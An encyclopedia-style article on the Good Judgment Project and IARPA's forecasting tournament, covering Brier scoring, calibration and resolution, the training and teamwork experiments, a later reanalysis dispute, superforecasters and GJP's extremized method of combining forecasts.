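# The Good Judgment Project, the IARPA forecasting tournament and superforecasting

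## The IARPA tournament, its scoring rule and the winning margin

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) was a university research team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, that recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of world events, such as a president leaving office by a given date or two navies clashing. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in, and won, a forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services. The tournament was part of IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. The team reported that brief training, teamwork, elite groups of top performers ("superforecasters") and a statistical method of combining forecasts each made its predictions more accurate. The 2015 book *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner,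 made those results famous. The project's data are among the largest bodies of evidence on whether people can learn calibration, which means stating probabilities that match how often events happen.

### Why an intelligence agency wanted scores

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how American intelligence agencies were blamed first for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission, the official inquiry, reported in 2005 that inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles of biological agents, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. It concluded that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments (quoted by the Arms Control Association).

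The first of these errors was a missed event and the second was a false alarm. An agency that corrects hard for one makes the other more likely. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers called the resulting blame game "accountability ping-pong". They proposed a measure of accuracy that both political parties would accept before the next failure.

A scoring rule cannot work on ordinary intelligence prose. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of talks, Tetlock (2015) said that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%, so an analyst who writes that something might happen can hardly be wrong. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) add in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that verbal estimates are hard to average or use in calculating expected costs and benefits. They describe the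 tournament as IARPA's proof that numerical, scored forecasting was workable.

Tetlock had already studied how well experts predict events when their forecasts aren't normally scored. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists for a study published as a book in 2005 (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The experts were persistently overconfident, giving probabilities more extreme than their accuracy justified. According to the essay *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not.

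The study became famous for finding that experts did no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock and Gardner object to that summary. The experts beat chance most easily on questions about the coming year, and their accuracy fell towards chance only on questions three to five years out. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), argued that because Tetlock had asked about controversial matters, the results do not show that experts are overconfident about the settled core of their fields. Moore and colleagues note that these experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability and no prompt feedback. The study therefore could not show whether overconfidence is a fixed trait of experts or a habit that develops when forecasts have no consequences.

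### How the tournament worked

IARPA invited proposals on 30 June 2010. According to Route Fifty's *Spymasters in search of forecasting software to enhance intell analysis* (2010), the agency complained that no one had worked out the best way to combine many people's forecasts using information about the forecasters, such as their past performance or attitude to risk.

Five teams entered the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes all five as university-based, but IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists only two universities among the prime contractors, George Mason and the University of California, Berkeley (one of GJP's two homes). The other three were Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory and Jacobs Strategic Solutions.

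Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose its own methods, but had to submit a probability for every open question by 9 a.m. Eastern time each day. The intelligence community chose the questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude to leadership turnover in Zimbabwe. Each question had a deadline and an outcome that an outsider could check. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. IARPA posed nearly 500 questions over four years. Most concerned events one month to one year ahead, a much shorter range than the one where Tetlock's experts had failed worst.

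An independent evaluator scored the daily forecasts. According to the US government's case study *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams competed against each other and against a benchmark, the unweighted average of a group of forecasters' judgments. Such an average is hard to beat because when many people guess independently, their errors partly cancel. Tetlock recalled that IARPA thought beating it by 20% would be ambitious in the first year, and set targets of 30%, 40% and 50% for the years after.

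### The Brier score

The official measure was the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Each possible outcome of a question is coded 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. In an example from Mellers and colleagues, a forecaster says an event is 90% likely, and therefore 10% likely not to happen.

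- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. GJP averaged each forecaster's scores over days and then over questions, so being right early improved a forecaster's score.

Many writers use a shorter version that counts only the squared error on "yes" and runs from 0 to 1. For a yes/no question, this halves the scores above, so the two in the example become 0.01 and 0.81, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Even within GJP, Mellers and colleagues use the 0 to 2 scale, while Tetlock and colleagues describe the same tournament's metric in the 0 to 1 form. Brier scores from different sources are comparable only if they use the same scale.

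The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. On the 0 to 1 scale the score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. Reporting 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Her expected score is therefore best when she reports what she believes, and statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Proper rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize misplaced certainty. Mellers and colleagues reran their analysis with two others, the logarithmic and spherical rules, and their main findings held.

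Offices don't reward forecasts the way the Brier score does. When Tetlock presented the project in 2015, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says 95% and is right has done fine, but one who says 100% and is right becomes "the go-to person". GJP paid its volunteers a flat sum regardless of accuracy and posted their Brier scores on leader boards, so accuracy earned them status but no extra money. Strictly, the proof above applies only to someone who wants a low average score. A volunteer who cared only about topping the board had some reason to gamble on extreme numbers, though the gamble was less likely to succeed the more questions there were.

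A score on a single question is very weak evidence of skill. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. GJP's best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved "yes". GJP's trained teams scored 1.44, about the same as a constant forecast of 15% would have scored. Untrained volunteers working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

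### Calibration is only part of accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the things she calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. Overconfidence is one way of missing that standard. Resolution is a different ability: how well her forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The Brier score contains both, and Mellers and colleagues split it up like this:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

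Computing the parts on the 0 to 1 scale starts with grouping the *N* forecasts by their stated probability. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ forecasts with probability *f*ₖ, and a fraction *o*ₖ of the events in that group happened. The fraction that happened across all the forecasts is *o*.

- Calibration = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
- Resolution = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)²
- Variability = *o*(1 − *o*)

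The names are confusing because the calibration term measures error, so its best value is 0, while higher resolution is better. Variability is a property of the questions, so forecasters deserve no credit or blame for it. For example, rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

Three hypothetical forecasters predict the same ten events, five of which happen. Forecaster A gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them happens. Forecaster B gives every event a 50% chance. Forecaster C gives 100% where A gives 80%, and 0% where A gives 20%.

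| Forecaster | Calibration | Resolution | Variability | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C: 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts are useless. C is badly overconfident but still beats B comfortably, because C knows something about the events. A course in calibration could lower C's score from 0.20 to 0.16, but it could not help B, who has no calibration error to remove and needs information or better reasoning about it. An improvement in Brier scores from a training programme therefore does not by itself show which term changed.

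GJP's volunteers had little calibration error to begin with. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people over three years and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%. The error was concentrated in the most confident forecasts. In the data of Mellers and colleagues, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth. The early forecasts of 100% were therefore wrong roughly as often as the forecasts Tetlock's experts had made with certainty, although the comparison is loose because the questions differed.

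### How large was the win?

GJP passed IARPA's fourth-year target in the first year. Moore and colleagues report that its lead after the second year was so large that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. All comparisons with rival teams therefore cover only the first two years.

Tetlock and colleagues write that GJP's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. This figure is hard to interpret because it treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one, and it includes the days when a long question stayed open after its answer had become obvious. It also needs a comparison, because on questions where the status quo usually holds, someone who always bet on no change would be on the right side fairly often too.

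The Brier margins are more informative, but they differ between published accounts. Two of the figures below come from Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who are at Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, and have a stake in the brand.

| Account | GJP's margin | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues | 60% | simple average of a control group whose members worked alone and untrained |
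| Tetlock and colleagues | 40% | the other teams |
| Tetlock and Gardner | 60% in year 1, 78% in year 2 | the official control group |
| Tetlock and Gardner | 30% to 70% | university-affiliated rivals |
| *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* | about 70% | the benchmark (unweighted average) |
| Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler | 35% to 72% | the four other academic and industry teams |

"60% better" most naturally means a Brier score 60% lower, say 0.20 where the control group got 0.50. On that reading, most of these figures are compatible. The margins over the plain average are the larger ones, as expected if the rivals also improved on it. The wide range of margins over the rivals suggests that their scores differed greatly. If GJP's score was 30% of the benchmark's, and the 35% to 72% range describes the same period, then the best rival scored a little under half the benchmark's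 figure and the worst did slightly worse than the plain average. The publisher's description at the front of *Superforecasting* uses 60% for a different comparison, between superforecasters and regular forecasters, so the figure is ambiguous unless the comparison is specified.

The size of GJP's win does not establish why it won. Four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters, according to the government case study. "We recruited more people than the other teams," Mellers told Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Tetlock has credited the reputation of his earlier work with attracting better volunteers, and has blamed the rivals' failure on mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Eva Chen, who worked for a losing team before joining GJP, attributed her old team's loss to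 concentrating on algorithms and neglecting the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of GJP's advantage over the other programmes' forecasters to recruiting and retaining better people. The contest between teams cannot separate the effect of recruitment and retention from the effect of anything GJP taught its forecasters. GJP could separate these effects only among its own volunteers, whom it assigned at random to training or no training, and to work alone or in teams.

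## The training and teamwork experiments, and the dispute over them

GJP ran its experiments inside the tournament, on the same volunteers whose forecasts it was submitting. Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years, in which 199 questions closed. In Year 1, GJP assigned each volunteer at random to no training, "scenario training" or "probability training". It also assigned each one at random to a way of forecasting:

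- alone
- alone, but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts (the "crowd-belief" condition)
- in an online team of up to 25 people, who could share news, reasons and criticism
- in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens

Because GJP ran all twelve combinations, it could measure the effect of training separately from the effect of working with others. The paper leaves out the market results and covers the other nine combinations, which started with an average of 177 people each.

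In Year 2, GJP dropped scenario training and the crowd-belief condition, and cut the maximum team size to 15. Some of that year's "untrained" volunteers had taken scenario training the year before, which probably hid part of the benefit of training. Team members also received extra lessons on explaining forecasts and criticizing each other constructively, so any benefit from teamwork includes the benefit of those lessons.

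The volunteers were not typical of the public. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They had also taken about two hours of psychological and political tests before making any forecasts.

### What the training taught

Both courses ran online at the start of the forecasting year and took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and keep their probabilities consistent, so that the chances of rival outcomes never added up to more than 100%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as very similar to the training intelligence analysts already received.

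Probability training began with reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases used to make a starting estimate from how often an outcome occurred. It also taught people to average estimates from polls, models and experts, extrapolate trends with care, and watch for common biases, particularly overconfidence. In one exercise, trainees stated how sure they were of their quiz answers and then learned how accurate they had been.

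Chang and colleagues use Iraq to illustrate reference classes. At the time of the 2003 invasion, about 13% of the world's countries (26 of 194) had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the Middle East the figure was about 17% (3 of 18). An analyst who started at 17% would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had them. The starting estimate depends heavily on the choice of class, though. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the rate among countries that had used such weapons would presumably be much higher.

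GJP kept revising the course, and by Year 3 it had the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

| Letter | Principle |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes (another name for reference classes) |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Post-mortem analysis of past forecasts |
| S | Select the right questions to answer |
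| K | Know the power players and their preferences |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions |
| O | Other perspectives should inform forecasts |
| W | Wildcards, accidents and black swans |

In Year 4, GJP changed S to advice on how much effort to give each question.

### How much accuracy improved

The table gives some of the average Brier scores (on the 0 to 2 scale) that Mellers and colleagues report for questions that stayed open at least a month. "Trained" means given probability training.

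| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, team, trained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
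| Year 2, team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.50 on yes/no questions, and in the first week the untrained people working alone didn't do much better than that. Training usually lowered the score by another 0.02 to 0.07. Teamwork lowered it by up to 0.10, mostly later in the time a question was open.

The Year 2 teams are the exception. In the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones, and in the last week they tied. In Year 2 the effect of training was statistically significant only in the middle period, although Mellers and colleagues had suggested that training might help most at the start of a question, by getting people to consider several reference classes. Across all forecasts, trained volunteers still beat untrained ones in both years, and untrained people working alone were well behind everyone else in Year 2.

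Crowd-belief forecasters, who could see other people's forecasts, beat those who worked entirely alone, and teams did better still. Part of the benefit of teamwork therefore seems to come from seeing others' numbers. Team members who commented more were more accurate, but the correlation was modest (about 0.2) and may only reflect that keen people do more of everything. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, an analysis of forecasting teams' conversations, found that teams did better when they were more cooperative and when they reasoned explicitly in probabilities.

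The published significance tests somewhat overstate the evidence for teamwork because they count each team member as a separate observation, although teammates shared information. Teams had up to 25 people, so there may have been only about two dozen teams in Year 1.

Chang and colleagues followed the training experiment for all four years. Probability training improved Brier scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. In Year 1, the average fell from 0.42 to 0.38. The gains were about 0.3 to 0.6 of a standard deviation across forecasters, which is a lot for less than an hour of teaching. Longer hours don't seem to explain the gains, because in Year 4 trained forecasters reported working 3.7 hours a week and untrained ones 4.1.

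Trained forecasters tended to update more often, which accounted for part of the benefit of training in Years 1 and 3 but no detectable part in Years 2 and 4. The estimated contribution in Years 1 and 3 was small, at about 0.02 on a standardized scale, compared with a total gap of around 0.1 between trained and untrained forecasters.

One weakness of the analysis is that it includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. Random assignment should have made the groups roughly equal in size at the start, but in Year 1, 152 untrained forecasters met this threshold, compared with 119 who had probability training and 113 who had scenario training. If training discouraged some people from answering that many questions, the trained forecasters who remained were no longer a random sample. This can't fully explain the gains, because the largest gain came in Year 2, when the counts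 were nearly equal (194 untrained and 205 trained).

Returning forecasters raise a similar difficulty, since they had chosen to come back and had met the participation threshold, so newcomers give a cleaner test. Their gains from training were 10%, 3% and 7% in Years 2 to 4. None was statistically significant individually, though all three were positive. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, also compared trained and untrained newcomers from those years, 413 people in all. The trained ones wrote longer explanations of their forecasts (about 43 words against 29), but the differences in accuracy were not significant. Because the trained newcomers were ahead by a third of a standard deviation in Year 2, this result is better read as a sign that the sample was too small than as evidence that training had no effect.

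It's also unclear which parts of the course worked. In Year 4, GJP asked trained forecasters to tick the CHAMPS KNOW principles they had used in each explanation they wrote. Using comparison classes had the strongest link to accuracy, while the four political principles (KNOW) as a group had none. But the data were self-reported, and forecasters can use a comparison class only when they can find one, so the questions where they used one may have been easier. Post-mortems were associated with much worse scores, which Chang and colleagues sensibly attributed to people doing post-mortems after bad forecasts.

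Practice alone did little to improve accuracy. From Year 2 onwards, forecasters who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In Year 3, untrained veterans scored worse than untrained newcomers (0.36 against 0.33).

### What happened to calibration

A better Brier score can come from better calibration or better resolution. Moore and colleagues examined calibration alone over the first three years by comparing forecasters' stated confidence in the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

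| Condition | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training halved overconfidence, partly by lowering their confidence and partly by making them right more often. Teamwork mainly made people right more often. People with both training and a team were about 1% overconfident, compared with about 3% overall (2.1% in the paper's results section). Training made a statistically significant difference among people working alone, but not among teams.

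Even the untrained people working alone were overconfident by about 4%, less than the subjects of earlier research. Moore and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found average overconfidence of 9%, and a figure of 12% for the experts in Tetlock's older study. All of GJP's volunteers used a form that required a probability for every possible outcome and received regular scores. Either may have helped, or GJP may just have attracted unusually careful people. Scores and experience don't seem to have improved calibration over the longer run, because people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first.

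A two-point drop in overconfidence is too small to explain much of the gain in accuracy. Being overconfident by 4.3 points on every yes/no question adds about 0.004 to a Brier score on the 0 to 2 scale (twice the square of 0.043), and being overconfident by 2.0 points adds about 0.001. The difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the Year 1 gain from training, which was 0.04. This estimate is rough, since real overconfidence was concentrated in the most confident forecasts, but most of the gain probably came from resolution. This fits the tests in Mellers and colleagues, where training had a clear effect on resolution in both years (p < .001) but a borderline effect on calibration (p = .04 in Year 1 and almost exactly .05 in Year 2). Scenario training also improved accuracy, and Moore and colleagues found that it did not improve calibration.

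A group's average overconfidence can be close to zero because some members are too sure and others not sure enough. Among people working alone, the standard deviation of overconfidence between individuals was 9.4 points without training and 9.7 with it. Some of this variation is luck, since someone who answers 65 questions will easily be off by 6 points by chance. Still, the training seems to have made everyone slightly more cautious without bringing individuals closer to their own correct level of confidence.

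The benefits of GJP's training seem to have lasted longer than those of earlier training. Moore and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of calibration training, followed by 22 one-hour test sessions. That study and a later one with six two-hour sessions found some benefit, but it faded with time and carried over poorly to other tasks. GJP's much shorter course reduced overconfidence by about the same amount throughout the forecasting year, on questions from many fields. But GJP tested people only on tournament questions, and they received scores all year. Nobody checked whether trained volunteers also became better calibrated outside the tournament, for example about how long their own work would take.

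### The reanalysis

GJP's volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when. A decade after the original paper, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* that this freedom had distorted the results. Someone who picks easy questions and waits until the answer is nearly obvious can get a good Brier score without being a good forecaster.

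Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing tests. A raw mark treats all questions alike. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is and how able each person is at the same time, from the whole pattern of answers. In the simplest version, a person with ability θ facing a question of difficulty *b* gets it right with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

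If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. A person who gets hard questions right therefore gets a higher ability estimate than someone who gets the same number of easy ones right. *An IRT forecasting model*, which adapts the idea to probability forecasts, gives the example of a sports match, where a correct 90% forecast earns the same Brier score whether the league's best team is playing its worst or two equals are meeting.

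Hauenstein and colleagues also accounted for strategy. As Mellers describes their model, it has one hidden variable for forecasting ability and two for strategy, which cover the choice of questions and the timing of forecasts. Part of a good record is attributed to strategy, and only the rest counts as ability. In the versions that best fitted the first two years of data, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. The strategy variables also helped distinguish superforecasters from everyone else, which makes it harder to say what superforecasters were good at.

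The suspicion is reasonable, because Mellers and colleagues themselves reported that team members attempted fewer questions than people working alone, and that trained people attempted fewer than untrained people in Year 1. The leader board also rewarded selectivity. A volunteer working alone who skipped a question received the median score of others in the same condition, so she had reason to answer only where she expected to do better than that. Timing matters even more. In Year 1, the average score for untrained people working alone improved by 0.13 between a question's first week and its last, about three times the gain from training. A modest difference in when people forecast could therefore create the appearance of a training gain or hide a real one.

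As a safeguard, the original analysis compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, so forecasters gained no advantage from picking questions that everyone found easy, though they could still gain one from picking questions they knew more about than others did. Mellers and colleagues also found that the effects survived after allowing for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. The two analyses of the same data therefore give different results, depending on how they model strategy.

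Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills that accurate forecasters must have, and so belong in the measure. How convincing this is depends on how the forecasts are used. A volunteer who knows which questions she understands is valuable to a large crowd, where someone else can take the rest. An intelligence analyst usually can't decline a question, and GJP itself had to send IARPA a forecast on every open question every day. Similarly, good timing is useful to readers of a forecast when it comes from noticing news and updating quickly, but not when it comes from waiting until the outcome is obvious.

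The reversed effects may also be misleading because the reanalysis adjusted for which questions people chose and when they forecast. People made these choices after GJP had assigned the training, so the training may have influenced them. If it did, adjusting for them removes part of the training's effect. It can also make training look harmful. Suppose training leads ordinary forecasters to tackle hard questions early, while only the most able untrained forecasters do so. Comparing trained and untrained people who made the same choices would then mean comparing ordinary forecasters with exceptional ones. It is unknown whether this happened in the reanalysis, but random assignment protects the original comparison from this bias.

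The calibration result is harder to explain by strategy than the accuracy result. Moore and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's deadline approached. If trained people had only answered easier questions or answered later, they should have been more confident than untrained people, but they were less confident and slightly more often right.

Mellers has proposed settling the dispute with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together. Everyone would forecast the same questions in the same period, and the researchers would again vary training and teamwork. If training still helped, it would be hard to argue that the original gains came only from strategy. If it did not, Mellers could still argue that the design had removed the skills that training improves. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's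 Wharton School, lists the study as a funded research proposal. No results appear to have been published by December 2026.

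## Superforecaster teams and the extremized crowd forecast

After Year 1, GJP took the top five forecasters from each of its twelve experimental conditions and put these 60 people in five elite teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues call this "tracking", the term for grouping school pupils by ability, and call the team members superforecasters. Because GJP selected within each condition, someone who came sixth in a strong condition could miss out despite having a better record than people chosen from a weak one. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), GJP ranked people by Brier score if they gave probabilities and by earnings if they traded in a prediction market.

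The name suggests a distinct kind of person, but Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) objected that there is no evidence of a natural gap between superforecasters and everyone else: "Two percent of forecasters were in the top two percent." GJP could have drawn the line at 1% or 5%. (The first 60 were really 2.7% of the 2,246 people who started Year 1.)

### How far ahead they were

These are the average Year 2 Brier scores, on the 0 to 2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

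| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On yes/no questions, a forecaster who was always 72% confident and right 72% of the time would score 0.40. If both figures were 85%, the score would be 0.25. The superforecasters did better in a question's first week than the trained teams in the middle weeks. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes a similar result from *Superforecasting*: over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

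Superforecasters also worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions compared with 61. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* adds that they were more likely than other groups to share news and ask their teammates questions.

The elite teams had better calibration and resolution than the trained ordinary teams. The difference in calibration was statistically clearer (*t* = 11.0, against 4.1 for resolution), but a consistent difference can still be small, and ordinary forecasters had little calibration error to remove. Mellers and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' accuracy "in large part" to resolution.

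Atanasov and Himmelstein found the same pattern among 515 GJP volunteers who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and used one half to predict accuracy on the other. Resolution predicted accuracy better than calibration did (correlations of 0.57 and 0.36).

### Were superforecasters found or made?

If the top scores of Year 1 had been mostly luck, the superforecasters should have fallen back towards the average in Year 2. Mellers and colleagues report no sign of this "regression to the mean" in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015). They report that the group held its accuracy for two years running, which rules out luck as the main explanation.

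As a group, superforecasters did better in Year 2 than stable skill alone would predict. Kokotajlo cites a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. With that correlation, a group that was two standard deviations better than average in Year 1 should be only 1.3 better in Year 2 (2 × 0.65), if nothing else changes. The superforecasters' lead did not shrink this way, which suggests that something about Year 2 made them better. Individuals did still fall back, with about 30% of superforecasters losing their status from one year to the next.

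The effect of elite teams is hard to isolate because several things changed at once. The superforecasters got excellent teammates, a flattering title and a reputation to defend, and they put in far more effort. GJP moved the whole group into elite teams, so no comparable forecasters stayed behind as a control. A cleaner design would have randomly assigned half of the best 120 people to elite teams and the other half to ordinary ones. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". This is plausible, but GJP's design can't show how large each part is.

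The first-week scores narrow the possible explanations slightly. Months of diligent updating can't explain a lead of 0.15 in the first week, when there was little news to respond to, but talent, good teammates or careful research before the first forecast could.

### How stable forecasting skill is, and what predicts it

Evidence from people outside the elite teams avoids some of this confusion. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years, excluding superforecasters. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed. People had tried about 15 of these on average. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions.

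A later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, gave similar results with different people. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) analysed one season with 326 volunteers and another with 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The table compares estimates of how well accuracy on one set of questions predicts accuracy on another.

| Source | What it compares | Correlation |
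|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, citing *Superforecasting* | One GJP year and the next | 0.65 |
| Atanasov and Himmelstein | Leader-board ranks in successive GJP years | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Atanasov and Himmelstein | Random halves of each person's GJP questions | 0.74 |
| Himmelstein and colleagues, volunteers | Earlier and later questions in a season | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Himmelstein and colleagues, paid workers | Earlier and later questions in a season | 0.54 to 0.66 |

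Random halves probably agree best because they cover the same months, so a person's free time and enthusiasm are the same in both. The lower figures are more useful to a tournament organiser who wants to know who will be good next year. Ranks based on prediction-market earnings were even less stable (0.25 and 0.18), which matters because 15 of the original 60 superforecasters came from the market conditions.

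Hauenstein and colleagues attributed part of the superforecasters' records to how they chose and timed their forecasts, so some of this stability could come from those habits rather than from judgment. But when Himmelstein and colleagues adjusted their measures of skill for question difficulty and timing, the adjusted measures were at least as stable as the unadjusted one.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues also measured which traits and activities correlated with accuracy. The table shows the size of each correlation. In every case, more of the trait or activity went with better scores.

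| Trait or activity | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence tests, combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge tests, combined | 0.22 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The top figure overstates the importance of updating, because frequent updaters make more of their forecasts late, when questions are easier. When the researchers looked only at first forecasts, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared. *Superforecasting* describes commitment to updating and self-improvement as about three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. Kokotajlo looked for data to support this claim and found none.

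The figure for intelligence is probably too low as a guide to the general public, because intelligence can't explain much of the variation in a group where nearly everyone is clever. On a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, the volunteers averaged 2.10 out of 3, almost the same as MIT students (2.18). The link between intelligence and accuracy also weakened during the tournament, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which fits the idea that practice partly makes up for lower ability.

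How people update seems to matter as well as how often. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that forecasters who moved in small steps did better than those who made big jumps (a correlation of 0.45 across different questions). People whose forecasts stayed close to the crowd's also tended to be accurate (0.60). An organiser can measure both before any question resolves.

Tests become much less useful once questions resolve. In both seasons that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, after only about 20 questions had resolved, people's activity and accuracy so far predicted their later accuracy better than tests did. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts they had made was the most informative part of that early record until about 40 questions had resolved, when accuracy became more informative.

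### How GJP combined its forecasts

GJP calculated its official forecasts from those of many volunteers. In outline, the method had four steps:

1. Discount old forecasts. One version that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe keeps only the most recent 72% of the forecasts on a question.
2. Give more weight to forecasters who have good records and update often.
3. Convert each probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and take the weighted average, *L*.
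4. Multiply *L* by a constant *a* greater than 1, and convert the result back into a probability: 1/(1 + e^(−*aL*)).

Log odds are 0 at 50%, rise without limit towards 100% and fall without limit towards 0%. Moving from 98% to 99% halves the chance of being wrong, so it should count as a much larger step than moving from 50% to 51%, and on this scale it does. (A forecast of exactly 100% has infinite log odds, so a program has to replace it with a slightly lower number.) The last step is called extremizing because it pushes the average away from 50%. The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues derived this rule from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes (Satopää 2014).

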